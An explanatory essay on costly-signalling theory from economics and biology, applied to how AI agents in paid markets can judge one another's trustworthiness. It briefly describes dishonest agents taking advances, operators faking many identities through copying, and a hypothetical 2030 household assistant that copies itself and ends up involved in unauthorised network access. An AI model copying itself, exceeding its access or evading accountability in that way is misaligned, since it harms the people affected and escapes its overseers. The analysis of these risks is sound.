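# Costly signals between AI agents when compute is cheap: handicaps, proof-of-work and staked deposits

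## Why is it hard for one AI agent to believe what another says about itself?

A costly signal is something one party does at its own expense to convince another of a fact about itself that the other can't check. A degree can convince an employer in this way and, on one theory, outsized antlers can convince a potential mate. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) traces the subject to two models from the 1970s, Michael Spence's of education and Amotz Zahavi's of animal display. Economists and biologists have been refining both models, and arguing over Zahavi's, ever since.

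The same problem now arises between AI agents. An AI agent is a program, usually with a large language model at its core, that plans and carries out tasks for its operator, the person or organisation that runs it and pays its bills. Some agents already spend money. x402, a payment protocol that appeared in May 2025, lets a program pay for data or computing power within an ordinary web request. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes a market in which agents also hire other agents for specialised work and manage funds for people. An agent that hires another has to judge whether the other will do the work or just take the money.

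### One meeting between strangers

Suppose a small archive runs an agent that needs a batch of old records transcribed. A second agent, with a different operator, offers to do the job and claims to be trustworthy. The buyer would have to pay part of the price in advance, and the two will never deal with each other again. A trustworthy seller delivers the work, collects the full price and gains V = $20 after expenses. A dishonest seller delivers nothing and keeps the advance, g = $8. Both figures are invented.

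The claim "I am trustworthy" costs nothing to send, so a seller will make it whenever it gains from being believed. If the buyer's belief is worth $20 to a trustworthy seller and $8 to a dishonest one, both will make the claim. Suppose half of the agents offering such work are dishonest. Before hearing the claim, the buyer should put the chance of an honest deal at one half. Because both kinds of seller send the same message, Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same chance afterward: (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

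Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not in itself change anyone's payoff. Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm that must put a new employee, Sally, into either a demanding job or an undemanding one. If Sally is able, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and the undemanding one, which bores her, is worth 0. If she is less able, the demanding job is worth 0 because of the stress and the undemanding one is worth 1. The firm can believe what Sally says about her ability, because a lie would put her in the job she values less. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and the firm can't easily monitor performance, so that job is worth 2 to Sally whatever her ability. She will then claim high ability in either case, and the claim carries no information. Farrell and Rabin explain that in cases between these two, where a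 speaker would like to exaggerate a little but not a lot, vague statements can remain believable when precise ones can't.

The archive's agent and the seller are in the second of Sally's situations. If they shared an operator, or if both stood to lose from a failed job, they would be closer to the first and could largely take each other's word. Farrell and Rabin also remark that people seem to lie less than game theory implies they should. That may reassure people dealing with each other, but it is less reassuring to a buyer dealing with a program whose instructions it has never seen.

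Technical standards for agents do not solve this problem. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, for instance, helps agents find one another, exchange messages and track tasks. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), existing protocols handle communication but do not address trust between unknown agents. The certificates that secure web traffic authenticate a domain, and decentralised identifiers establish an identity, but neither is evidence of how the holder behaves.

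### Senders, receivers and types

The standard game-theory model of such encounters is the signalling game, which Sobel sets out in general form. One agent, the sender, knows its own type and chooses a signal. The type is a hidden trait that the other agent, the receiver, would like to know, such as quality, wealth or, here, trustworthiness. The receiver starts with some estimate of how common each type is, sees the signal but not the type, and then decides how to act.

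In an equilibrium of this game, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, and the receiver's beliefs match what each type of sender does. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different signal, so the receiver can infer the type completely. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal and the receiver learns nothing from it, as happened with the claim of trustworthiness. There are also mixed cases, in which some types share a signal and others send distinct ones. Biologists call a signal honest if the receiver can correctly infer the sender's type from it on average, whatever the sender's intentions.

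### The honesty condition

Suppose the buyer accepts every seller that gives a certain signal and turns away the rest, and that a seller gets nothing if the buyer turns it away. Write c_T for what the signal costs a trustworthy agent and c_D for what it would cost a dishonest one. A trustworthy agent will send the signal if V − c_T is at least zero. A dishonest agent will stay away if g − c_D is zero or less. The signal therefore separates the two types when

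c_T ≤ V and c_D ≥ g.

The signal must cost the trustworthy agent no more than that agent gains from being accepted, and it must cost the dishonest agent at least as much as that agent gains. If the cost equals the gain, the agent is indifferent, and the usual convention is to assume it does what the equilibrium requires. A bare claim fails the second condition because it costs the dishonest agent nothing (c_D = 0), while the gain from acceptance, g, is $8.

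The condition limits how much a trustworthy agent spends on a signal but sets no minimum, which matters for Zahavi's principle that reliable signals have to be wasteful. Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee separation, where trustworthy and untrustworthy agents send different signals. Sobel shows that signalling games typically have many equilibria, including pooling ones, where both types send the same signal. If buyers ignore a signal, no seller has a reason to spend anything on it.

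The idea goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which used it to explain why employers might pay more for education even if education taught nothing useful. *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) gives a compact version called the college game. Students are either smart or daft, and college doesn't change which they are. Attending takes time and effort worth 1 to a smart student and 3 to a daft one. Being hired is worth 2 to either. An employer gains 2 from hiring a smart student and loses 2 from hiring a daft one. If the employer hires only those who attended, a smart student nets 2 − 1 = 1 by attending, and so attends. A daft student would net 2 − 3 = −1, and so stays at home. The employer then hires only smart students and has no reason to change its rule. In the notation above, V and g are both 2, c_T is 1 and c_D is 3, so both halves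 of the condition hold.

A credible signal can leave the group better or worse off. In Gupta and colleagues' example, fewer than half of students are smart, so without college as a signal the employer would hire nobody and the total payoff would be lower. If three quarters of students are smart, their numbers give the opposite result. Without college, the employer would hire everybody and gain an average of 1 per student, and each student would get 2, for a total of 3 per student. With college, the employer gains an average of 1.5 per student and students get an average of 0.75, for a total of 2.25. Signalling then benefits the employer but lowers the total. Spence found a similar result in his own model, where signalling always leaves the less productive workers worse off.

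Spence's model has two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. A level of education y costs the first group y and the second group y/2. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least some level y* and a wage of 1 to everyone else. The less productive group gets no education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive group gets exactly y* if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Any y* between 1 and 2 satisfies both conditions, so there are infinitely many separating equilibria, in which the employer can tell the two groups apart by their education. Raising y* within that range costs the more productive group more and gives the employer no new information.

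### Different costs or different benefits

Spence called it a critical assumption that signalling costs less for more productive workers. His model needs this assumption because being taken for a productive worker raises the wage by 1 for both groups. When the prize is the same for both types (V equals g), a signal that costs them the same amount either attracts both or repels both, except when the cost exactly equals the prize. For the signal to distinguish the types, its cost has to differ between them.

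The cost of a signal need not differ between types if the gain from being believed does. In the archive's case, that gain is $20 for a trustworthy seller (V) and $8 for a dishonest one (g), so a $10 fee for every seller would separate them. The trustworthy seller would pay it and come out $10 ahead, while the dishonest one would lose $2 by paying. Both would pay a $5 fee, and neither would pay $25. Any common fee from $8 to $20 works. This is separation by differential benefit, because the types the receiver wants to let in gain more from being believed, whereas the college game relies on differential cost.

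Sobel's more general requirement, the single-crossing condition, covers both routes. The types the receiver is looking for must need a smaller improvement in the receiver's response to make up for a slightly costlier signal. That improvement is the signal's extra cost divided by the value the sender puts on a better response, so it can be smaller either because the signal costs them less or because they value acceptance more.

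The differential benefit can disappear if a dishonest agent is able to take enough. If the archive paid $30 in advance, g would exceed V, and any common fee large enough to deter the dishonest seller would drive away the honest one first. Gatta and colleagues model a version of this in which a better reputation brings an agent more business, and so more that it can steal.

Spence notes in a footnote that the cost of a signal can vary with one trait and not with another, so the same signal can inform some employers and be useless to others. This limit also applies to the signals proposed for AI agents. A signal that only well-funded operators can afford may be good evidence of wealth, but it is evidence of trustworthiness only if sending it costs trustworthy agents less or benefits them more.

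### Three devices

Compute burning means using computation, in a way others can verify, only to send a message. Gupta and colleagues call the wider practice resource burning, which also includes using bandwidth, memory and human effort.

Proof-of-work is a puzzle that takes computation to solve and almost none to check. In 1993 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed such puzzles as a defence against junk email.

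A staked deposit is money or another asset that an agent locks up and gets back unless someone finds that it has misbehaved. Slashing means taking some or all of the deposit as a penalty.

Designers of agent markets are already turning to at least one kind of costly signal, the staked deposit. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, provides public registries of agents' identities, reputations and validations. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* describes a scheme built on ERC-8004 that relies on clients' ratings for low-stakes jobs and requires stronger evidence as the stakes rise. For high-stakes jobs, other parties rerun the work with money at risk, or the proof comes from cryptography or secure hardware.

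### What is particular to AI agents

Spence observed that job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for telling the truth, so signalling costs take the place of reputation for them. An AI agent can make thousands of deals a day, but its reputation is attached to a name, and it can change its name. Gatta and colleagues study an agent that can behave well and keep its standing, or cheat once and start again from a lower position. If it cheats, it loses the future business that its standing would have brought, plus whatever it takes to become active again. If a new identity takes little to acquire and a good record is quick to rebuild, both losses are small. Like Spence's job seekers, the agent then can't rely on reputation to be believed, however often it trades.

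Agents can also copy themselves. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) write in *How to Count AIs* that AIs can "copy, split, merge, swarm, and vanish at will", and they open with an invented case set in 2030. A household assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, and the copies bring in agents from other companies. Three months later, federal investigators ask about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody takes responsibility for the agent that approved the connection. Copying also lets one operator pose as many independent parties, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack.

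Spence distinguished signals, which a person can alter at some cost, from indices, which a person can't alter, such as age. An employer can use both, but a buyer looking at an unfamiliar agent has almost no indices, because the operator can change the name, the description and the underlying model. The exception is a link to an identifiable operator, which, if reliable, lets a court or a platform punish a lie. Arbel and colleagues want the law to require such a link, along the lines of the Know Your Customer rules in banking. But cryptocurrency systems, on which several agent markets run, let anyone create accounts and move funds without registration or identification, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

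Because transfers are easy, an operator can also give an agent any budget. In the college game, the less able student loses 3 by attending and can't send someone cleverer to sit through the lectures. An operator can do something similar for an agent by renting more computing power or having a stronger model do the task. How hard a signal is to send then depends on what the operator can buy, which may have little to do with whether the agent will keep its word. Gupta and colleagues assume that an attacker can create any number of identities but controls only so many machines, and resource burning relies on that limit. A very rich operator may be able to run a great many machines before reaching it.

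## What did Zahavi claim and what did Grafen prove?

The honesty condition doesn't require a trustworthy agent to spend anything on its signal. Amotz Zahavi, a biologist at Tel Aviv University, thought that honest senders had to spend wastefully, and he argued this with almost no mathematics. In 1990 Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, published a mathematical model and said it vindicated Zahavi. Honest signals are costly under Grafen's theorem, but the costs keep signals honest in a different way from the one Zahavi first described.

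### The handicap as a test

Charles Darwin attributed the peacock's tail to the taste of peahens but did not explain why they have it. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher suggested that such a taste could reinforce itself. Once females prefer long tails, a female who mates with a long-tailed male has sons that other females will prefer, so tails can grow far beyond the length that usefully indicates a male's health. In *Mate Selection* (1975), Zahavi doubted that this could last. He argued that females judge males by voice, colour, movement and form together, and that a female still swayed by one inflated feature would end up with a worse mate than one who ignored it.

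Zahavi proposed that a peacock's long tail is useful to peahens because it is dangerous to him. It makes him easier for predators to see and slows his escape, so a long-tailed male that is still alive has passed a test that short-tailed males haven't taken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of young males are strong and half weak, that long tails are equally common in both groups, and that 80% of strong long-tailed males survive to breed but only 20% of weak ones do. Then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80% of the long-tailed males a female meets are strong. A longer and more dangerous tail would weed out more of the weak males.

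Darwin and Fisher had treated the harm ornaments do to a male's survival as a side effect of the female's preference. Zahavi argued that her preference works only if it picks out a feature that makes its bearer less likely to survive. He reasoned that a harmless marker that merely tended to go with good genes could lose that link, and weak males could then carry it as a bluff. He also expected ornaments to impair whatever quality the female cares about, so in a species where escaping predators matters, they would make escape harder.

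Zahavi admitted that the female would do better with an equally strong male without a cumbersome tail, if she could identify him. The handicap is worth having only while the gain from knowing a mate's quality exceeds the loss from mating with a handicapped male.

Zahavi applied the idea to many kinds of behavior. Warblers leave cover to sing, and some birds dance every day in the same exposed places. He thought these displays showed how much risk a male can survive. Kittiwakes, gulls that nest on cliffs, fight fiercely for sites in the middle of the colony while well-protected sites elsewhere stay empty. Predators rarely reach the cliffs, so safety doesn't explain the fights, but the birds in the middle do breed more successfully, and Zahavi suggested that winning a central site is the test. He made the same argument about territories larger than a family needs. He also wrote that his cases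 did not prove the principle and that each had other possible explanations.

### The sceptics and Zahavi's reply

John Maynard Smith, the British biologist who brought game theory into the study of evolution, was one of Zahavi's first critics. In a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle*, he recalled that he had first urged Zahavi to write the idea down and publish it so that others could examine it properly. When asked how cost and handicap were related, he said he couldn't explain because the model was purely verbal and he didn't understand it.

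Maynard Smith's main objection was that a female who chooses a handicapped male may pass his strength on to her young, but she also passes on the handicap, so it isn't obvious that the young benefit overall. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, review three genetic models from the 1970s that tested this, and none supported Zahavi. In one of them, by Davis and O'Donald, any advantage to choosy females soon disappeared. Richard Dawkins argued that if females preferred handicaps as such, males should evolve with one leg and one eye. As late as 1986, the biologist Mark Kirkpatrick concluded from several further models that the handicap mechanism does not work.

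Zahavi (1977), in *The Cost of Honesty*, replied that his critics had treated the handicap as a fixed burden, whereas real animals adjust the size of an ornament to their condition. Young or weak deer, for example, often grow small antlers or none. Zahavi added that an ornament of a given size probably burdens a strong animal less than a weak one. An animal that grew a larger ornament than it could support would die of it, and the rest could advertise honestly with very little burden.

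His genetic example shows how this differs from the 1975 argument. Suppose a gene has two versions, A and a. Animals with two copies of a survive to mate but fail to raise young, so potential mates need to avoid them. Suppose also that a marker kills these animals and slightly lowers the survival of any others that carry it. Every living animal with the marker is then a sound mate, and the marker does serious harm only to animals that would fail to raise young.

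Zahavi never gave up the idea that waste itself makes signals honest. In their 1997 book, he and Avishag Zahavi wrote that the waste "is just what makes the advertisement reliable". Penn and Számadó therefore identify two hypotheses in his writings: that signals are honest because they are wasteful, and that they are honest because animals invest in them according to their condition.

### Grafen's model

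Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, takes up the idea that animals choose how much to advertise. His senders are males and his receivers are females, though he notes that the same mathematics would fit a stag roaring at a rival or a chick begging its parents for food. The model has three variables:

- q is a male's true quality, which he can't change and females can't see.
- a is the amount of advertising he does, which he can set at any level above some minimum.
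- p is his perceived quality, which is what females take his quality to be when they see a.

A male's fitness, roughly his expected number of offspring, is a function w(a, p, q), where a is how much he advertises, p is the female's estimate of his quality, and q is his true quality. A female loses fitness whenever her estimate is too high or too low. Males follow a rule A(q) that gives the amount of advertising for each quality, and females follow a rule P(a) that gives the quality they infer from each amount. The pair of rules is evolutionarily stable if no male would gain by advertising at a different level and no female would gain by interpreting advertising differently. This is an equilibrium of a signalling game, with natural selection in place of deliberate choice.

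Write w_a for the change in a male's fitness when he advertises slightly more, with p and q held fixed, and w_p for the change when females think slightly better of him, with a and q held fixed. Grafen assumes that

w_a < 0, w_p > 0, and w_a / w_p is strictly increasing in q.

The first two assumptions mean that advertising is costly and that a good reputation is valuable. The third means that a better male loses less fitness for each unit he gains from being thought better. Grafen's wording can suggest the opposite, because he writes that the ratio of the marginal cost of advertising to the marginal advantage of a better assessment must increase with quality. But w_a is negative, so the ratio w_a / w_p is also negative and increases by moving toward zero. With cost counted as a positive number, the condition is that −w_a / w_p falls as q rises. This is the single-crossing condition again,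 for a continuous range of types instead of two.

In one half of his result, Grafen shows that an honest equilibrium exists under these assumptions, provided that w is smooth enough and the range of qualities has no gaps. In that equilibrium, better males advertise more, females infer each male's quality exactly, and better males have higher fitness even after subtracting the fitness they lose by advertising.

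He finds the equilibrium by working up from the bottom. Females will identify the worst male as the worst whatever he does, so he has no reason to advertise above the minimum. Above him, each male must be content with his own level. A little more advertising costs him −w_a and improves his perceived quality by P′(a), the slope of the females' rule, which is worth P′(a) × w_p to him. The two must balance, so

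P′(a) = −w_a / w_p,

where both slopes are those of the male whose true quality is P(a). The third assumption then keeps everyone in place. A better male at the same level would find more advertising cheap for what it brings him and would go higher, while a worse male would find it expensive and would go lower.

In the other half, Grafen argues in reverse. He assumes only that some stable signalling system exists, that males gain from being thought better, and that better males advertise more. Females must then be inferring quality correctly, since otherwise they would do better to interpret the signal differently. Advertising must be costly at the margin, because otherwise every male would do more of it. And the ratio w_a / w_p must increase with quality, at least around the levels of advertising that males use, because otherwise a better male would have no reason to advertise more than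 a worse one.

Grafen's reverse argument, that any trait that does signal quality must be a handicap, persuaded many biologists because it makes handicaps a requirement for such signals rather than one possibility. He concluded that honesty "necessitates waste". Researchers soon cited Zahavi and Grafen together for the principle, although Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's model is not a handicap model at all. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) have since extended that case in *A general signalling theory*. Fromhage (2022) is milder in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*. He calls Grafen's model perfectly Darwinian but objects to the talk of waste.

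Grafen also dealt with part of Maynard Smith's objection. In a second version of the model, females care about a male's chance of survival after advertising, so the harm it does him also affects them. An honest equilibrium still exists, but males advertise less. A companion paper adds the genetics.

Grafen limited his claims to what he called persuasive signals, whose senders always want a higher assessment than they deserve. Honeybee workers that share a mother who mated only once have no such conflict of interest, so he expected their signals about food or the hive's temperature to be clear and easy to produce.

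### A worked example

Suppose a sender of quality q advertises by an amount a, receivers judge its quality to be p, and its payoff is p − a/q. Being judged one unit better raises any sender's payoff by 1, while each unit of advertising lowers it by 1/q, which is a smaller loss for better senders. Assume the lowest quality is 1 and the minimum amount of advertising is 0.

Here w_a = −1/q and w_p = 1, so the ratio is −1/q, which increases with q as Grafen requires. The equation for the receivers' rule becomes P′(a) = 1/P(a), with P(0) = 1. Its solution is P(a)² = 1 + 2a, and turning this round gives the amount that each sender advertises:

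A(q) = (q² − 1)/2.

A sender of quality 1 does not advertise, one of quality 2 advertises at level 1.5, and one of quality 3 advertises at level 4. The table shows what each would receive at its own level and at the others' levels.

| True quality | Advertises 0, taken for 1 | Advertises 1.5, taken for 2 | Advertises 4, taken for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | **1.25** | 1 |
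| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | **1.67** |

Each sender does best at the advertising level for its own quality. Advertising reduces the payoff of the sender of quality 3 by 4/3, leaving 3 − 4/3 = 5/3. The same advertising would reduce the payoff of the sender of quality 1 by 4, leaving 3 − 4 = −1, instead of the 1 it gets by not advertising.

Advertising lets receivers learn each sender's quality, but it leaves the senders worse off as a group. If quality were spread evenly from 1 to 3 and nobody could advertise, receivers would assume every sender was a 2, and each sender would get 2. With advertising, even the best sender nets only 1.67. Yet no sender would gain by stopping alone, because receivers would then assume its quality was 1.

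### Which part of the cost keeps the signal honest?

If advertising instead costs the same for every sender, the payoff is p − a. Senders would then be content at different levels only if the receivers' rule were P(a) = 1 + a, which gives a sender of any quality a net payoff of exactly 1 at every level. The sender of quality 1 could therefore advertise as much as the sender of quality 3 without losing anything. Advertising costs as much as it did for the sender of quality 1 in the first example, but it no longer keeps senders honest, because honesty in that example depended on the difference in cost between senders.

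Senders can also differ in how much they benefit from a good assessment. In the payoff qp − a, each unit of advertising costs every sender 1, but a good assessment is worth more to better senders. The ratio w_a / w_p is again −1/q, so the equilibrium amounts of advertising are the same as in the table. Grafen's condition therefore covers separation by differential cost and by differential benefit. His verbal summary, that the same signal must cost a better male less, is narrower than what he proved.

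The result that most resembles Zahavi's principle is that, at equilibrium, every sender above the lowest quality bears a cost for advertising. That cost depends heavily on who else is in the population. A sender of quality 3 has to outdo senders of quality 2.99, whose costs are almost the same as its own, and they have to outdo those just below them, and so on down. If there are no senders between qualities 1 and 3, the sender of quality 1 gains 2 by passing for a 3, so advertising of 2 is enough to deter it. The sender of quality 3 then has a cost of 2/3 instead of 4/3, and its signal is just as honest.

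Grafen found the same sensitivity at the bottom of the quality range. In his illustration, advertising by good males grows without limit as the quality of the worst male approaches zero, because adding worse males raises the amount that all better males must advertise.

### When costs and benefits multiply

The worked example subtracts the cost from the benefit, as if both were money. The biologist Thomas Getty objected that mating signals seldom work like this. Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, explains that the usual models keep a signal's costs separate from its benefits and often assume that a successful courtship is worth the same to every male, whereas a better male may turn one courtship into more surviving young. Survival and mating success also multiply, since a male that does not survive cannot mate, however attractive he is. Getty wanted biologists to drop the word "handicap".

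In Grafen's own illustration, a male's fitness is his chance of survival multiplied by his number of mates. His chance of survival starts at q, and advertising at level a, which is at least 1, reduces it to q^a. If he survives, his number of mates is proportional to p^r, where p is the quality females infer from his advertising and a larger r means choosier females. With r = 3, which is roughly like females picking the best of four males, and a lowest quality of 0.2, a male of quality 0.8 advertises at about 6.9. This cuts his chance of survival to about 0.21, close to the worst male's 0.2, while a male of quality 0.44 has a chance of only about 0.08. The best male still has by far the highest fitness, because if he survives he has 64 times as many mates as the worst. Someone trying to measure the ornament's harm to survival by comparing males with large and small ornaments would therefore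 find no steady relationship.

In this illustration, each extra unit of advertising multiplies a male's chance of survival by his quality, q. Going from level 5 to level 6 takes a male of quality 0.8 from about 0.33 to 0.26, and a male of quality 0.4 from 0.010 to 0.004. The better male loses about ten times as much survival, but the signal still separates the two because he loses only a fifth of his chance of survival while the other loses three fifths. So signalling doesn't always have to cost better senders less in absolute terms, and Getty was right to attack that rule. Hurd presents the objection as one to Grafen's model, but Grafen's general condition doesn't need costs and benefits to be separate, so the objection damages the simplified versions of the model and the rule itself more than the theorem.

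Sellers in the archive's market pay for signals in dollars and earn dollars, so subtracting a signal's cost from the seller's earnings works well enough as a model. It would work less well if the signal used up something the seller needed for the work itself, such as computing capacity before a deadline.

### Honest on average

Signals are perfectly honest in Grafen's equilibrium because a sender's quality always determines its advertising costs. He didn't expect this in nature. Suppose some senders of quality 1 have the advertising costs of a sender of quality 3. They face the same payoffs as a real 3, so they too will advertise at level 4, and receivers can't tell them apart. If they make up one in ten of the senders at that level, the average quality there is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Receivers should then mark everyone at that level down to 2.8, which would change what other senders choose.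 Grafen described cheats as "a kind of tax on the meaning of the signal".

*Dishonesty and the Handicap Principle* (Johnstone and Grafen, 1993) showed formally that the handicap principle can't rule out dishonesty entirely if senders use several different strategies at equilibrium. Signals need to be honest only on average, and Johnstone and Grafen concluded that real signals will almost never be perfectly honest. Hurd compares the receiver to someone in a city where 5% of $20 bills are counterfeit, so every shop accepts a $20 bill as $19. People keep using the bills, and nobody who knows the rate is really deceived.

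How much cheating a receiver can tolerate depends on how much it gains from honest signalers and loses to dishonest ones. If the archive's buyer gains $12 from a good transcription and loses its $8 advance on a bad one, it should keep accepting sellers that give the signal as long as at least 40% of them are honest, because 0.4 × 12 = 0.6 × 8. Below that share, it should ignore the signal.

Grafen uses warning colours as an example of a signal whose honesty rests on a coincidence. Bright colours deter predators that have learned to avoid nasty-tasting prey but attract others, so only species that can withstand being conspicuous to all predators will be bright. The colour directly reveals this ability. Predators can treat bright colour as a sign of nastiness only because species with this ability tend to taste nasty, though some edible species are bright too. Grafen points out that warning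 colours would not have evolved if the correlation between the two traits had happened to be zero or negative.

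## Does an honest signal have to be expensive?

Grafen concluded that honest signals must be costly, and most biologists came to agree. His critics distinguish two costs. The equilibrium cost is what honest senders incur for the signal once behaviour has settled. The cost of cheating is what a sender would incur by sending a signal that didn't fit its type. For the archive's sellers these are c_T and c_D, and a buyer needs only c_D to be large to keep dishonest sellers out.

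Suppose the archive's agent asks every seller to transcribe the first part of the batch before receiving the advance. A trustworthy seller would do that work anyway, so the request costs it nothing extra, as long as it trusts the buyer to complete the deal. A dishonest seller planned to do no work. If the first part takes $9 of computing and checking, it would have to spend $9 to collect the $8 advance, so it stays away. A signal can therefore be honest even when its equilibrium cost is zero.

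An expensive signal isn't necessarily honest, either. Suppose the buyer asks instead for a demonstration that costs a trustworthy seller $15 to run but costs dishonest sellers only $6 because they use stolen computing accounts. The trustworthy seller comes out $5 ahead by giving the demonstration and the dishonest one comes out $2 ahead, so both give it. The buyer can't use it to tell them apart, even though it costs the trustworthy seller $15.

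### How the critics built their case

Hurd showed in 1995 that honest signals can be free, using a game with a small set of signals and responses in place of Grafen's continuous scales. In this game, a high-quality sender uses the stronger signal if its extra cost over the weaker one is no more than its extra benefit. A low-quality sender avoids the stronger signal if, for that sender, the extra cost is at least as large as the extra benefit. Each sender's choice depends only on the differences in cost and benefit between the two signals, so reducing the cost of both by the same amount for high-quality senders changes nobody's choice. If the reduction is large enough, the stronger signal costs high-quality senders nothing or even has a negative cost.

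Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom made the same case for continuous quality in 2001. In their model, as Fraser (2011) describes it in *Costly signalling theories*, a sender can advertise any quality up to its true one without penalty, but dies if it advertises more. A sender of quality 3 does best to advertise 3, because advertising 2 would lose part of the benefit and advertising 3.1 would be fatal. Receivers can therefore believe every signal, and honest senders lose nothing by signalling. The three biologists concluded that, contrary to the main tenet of costly signalling theory, "waste is not necessary".

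Számadó argued in 2011 that if the cost of cheating keeps a signal honest, biologists can't explain its honesty by measuring what it costs honest animals.

Penn and Számadó then reviewed the earlier papers to find out how the other view had become standard. Part of their answer is that biologists used "handicap" in several senses, including a signal that lowers survival, one that costs more than it needs to, and one that is honest because it is costly. They cite the biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard, who remarked that almost every trait costs something to produce or maintain. In the loosest sense, then, nearly every trait is a handicap, and evidence that a signal costs something seems to support the strictest sense when it supports only the loosest. They also argue that Grafen made a logical error, because his assumptions lead to honest signals that cost something, but it doesn't follow that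 the cost makes them honest.

Part of Grafen's reverse argument, from honesty to cost, still holds, because advertising does have to be costly at the margin. But that concerns the cost of the next unit of advertising, while waste and handicaps concern the total cost. A sender can face a high cost for claiming slightly more than it should and still incur no cost for the claim it makes.

### The trade-off function

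*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) works out the full range of cost schedules that can keep a sender honest. In its model, the receiver holds a resource, such as food for a chick, and decides how much to hand over. In the simplest case, the resource is the receiver's good opinion. Let q be the sender's true quality, as before, and p the quality it claims and the receiver believes. B(p) is the sender's benefit from being believed to have quality p. T is the net value to the sender of the claim's other effects, negative for a cost and positive for a gain. The sender's payoff is w = B + T.

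For honesty to be the sender's best choice, w must reach a peak at p = q. The slope of w is zero at a peak, so the slope of T there must exactly cancel the slope of B. The curve must also bend downward on both sides. Any smooth function that meets both requirements has the form

T(q, p) = D(q) − B′(q)(p − q) − (½B″(q) + ε)(p − q)² + …

where B′ and B″ are the first and second derivatives of B at the honest claim and ε is any positive number.

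When the sender is honest, p − q is zero and only D(q) remains, so D(q) is what an honest sender of quality q pays or receives. Neither requirement restricts D(q), which can be negative, zero or positive. Számadó and colleagues plot a case in which it rises and falls like a wave as quality increases. Honesty does fix the slope with respect to p at −B′(q), so close to the truth, claiming a little more must cost the sender exactly as much as it brings in.

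Suppose being taken for a p is simply worth p, so that B′ is 1 and B″ is 0. Set D(q) to zero and ε to ½. Then

T(q, p) = −(p − q) − ½(p − q)².

An honest sender of quality 3 pays nothing and gets 3. If a sender of quality 1 claims to be a 3, T is −2 − 2 = −4, so it ends up with 3 − 4 = −1 instead of the 1 it would get by telling the truth. The table gives the payoff from each claim.

| True quality | Claims 1 | Claims 2 | Claims 3 |
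|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | **2** | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | **3** |

The earlier example of Grafen's model, in which the sender's payoff was p − a/q, fits the same formula. There D(q) is −(q² − 1)/(2q) and ε is 1/(2q), so an honest sender of quality 3 has D = −4/3, the amount it lost by advertising. Replacing that D with zero would raise this sender's payoff by 4/3 whatever it claimed. Its best claim would still be 3, and no other sender would have a new reason to lie. D(q) can vary freely because it doesn't depend on the claim and so can't affect which claim is best.

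According to Számadó and colleagues, Grafen and others found positive costs because modellers added two further assumptions for biological reasons. One is that a signal's cost always rises with its intensity. The other is that the worst senders don't signal and have no signalling cost. Together these rule out signals with zero or negative cost before the analysis begins. The assumptions may be true of many animals, but the need for waste then comes from them and not from the requirements of honesty.

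Honest signals can also be free or even profitable when costs and benefits are multiplied together, as survival and mating success are. The required slope then depends on D(q) itself. If a slightly larger claim raises the benefit by 1%, it must lower the other factor by 1%.

How free such a signal is depends partly on what it is compared with. In the table's example, a sender of quality 3 that claimed 2.9 would receive a small bonus of 0.095, which it gives up by telling the truth. Any smooth schedule with D(q) = 0 rewards slight understatement in this way. The schedule of Lachmann and colleagues doesn't, because it has a sharp corner where a sender saves nothing by understating its quality and loses everything by exaggerating it. The formula guarantees only that small lies don't benefit the sender. Its later terms are unrestricted, and some choices of them would make a very large lie beneficial,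 though the simple function in the example doesn't.

A larger gap is that the formula doesn't explain what ties the cost to the hidden trait. T contains q, which the receiver can't see. The operator of an agent market could not refund 4/3 to every seller of quality 3 without knowing which sellers those were, and if it relied on their claims, the refund would reward lying. Something about the sender or the task has to make a false claim cost more than a true one, without anyone knowing in advance which is which. In the archive's case, the request for early work does this, because early work is useful only to a seller that plans to do the job.

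### Where cheap honesty could come from

Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, propose a way for animals to acquire such a link. They start before signalling begins, with a trait that has another use, such as a bird's tail in flight, and assume that the best tail length for flying increases with the bird's quality. Females can then judge a male's quality from his tail length without any disadvantage to males. Biologists call such a trait a cue. Once females respond to it, every male gains by growing his tail a little longer than is best for flying.

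A weak male who copies a strong male's tail has to move further from his own best length than the strong male does, so his flight suffers more. This difference arises without a separate assumption that exaggeration harms weak males more. Its size depends on β, the increase in best tail length per unit of quality. When β is large, copying impairs a weak male's flight so much that strong males hardly need to exaggerate to stand apart, but when β is small, copying does little harm and strong males have to exaggerate a lot.

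In one model, a male's fitness falls along a bell curve as his tail departs from the best length for flying. With the other quantities set to 1, the exaggeration of high-quality males approaches 1/β. Before counting the gain in matings, this exaggeration reduces fitness by about 12% for β = 2, 39% for β = 1, and 86% for β = 0.5. Signalling is honest in all three cases because faking would reduce fitness too much.

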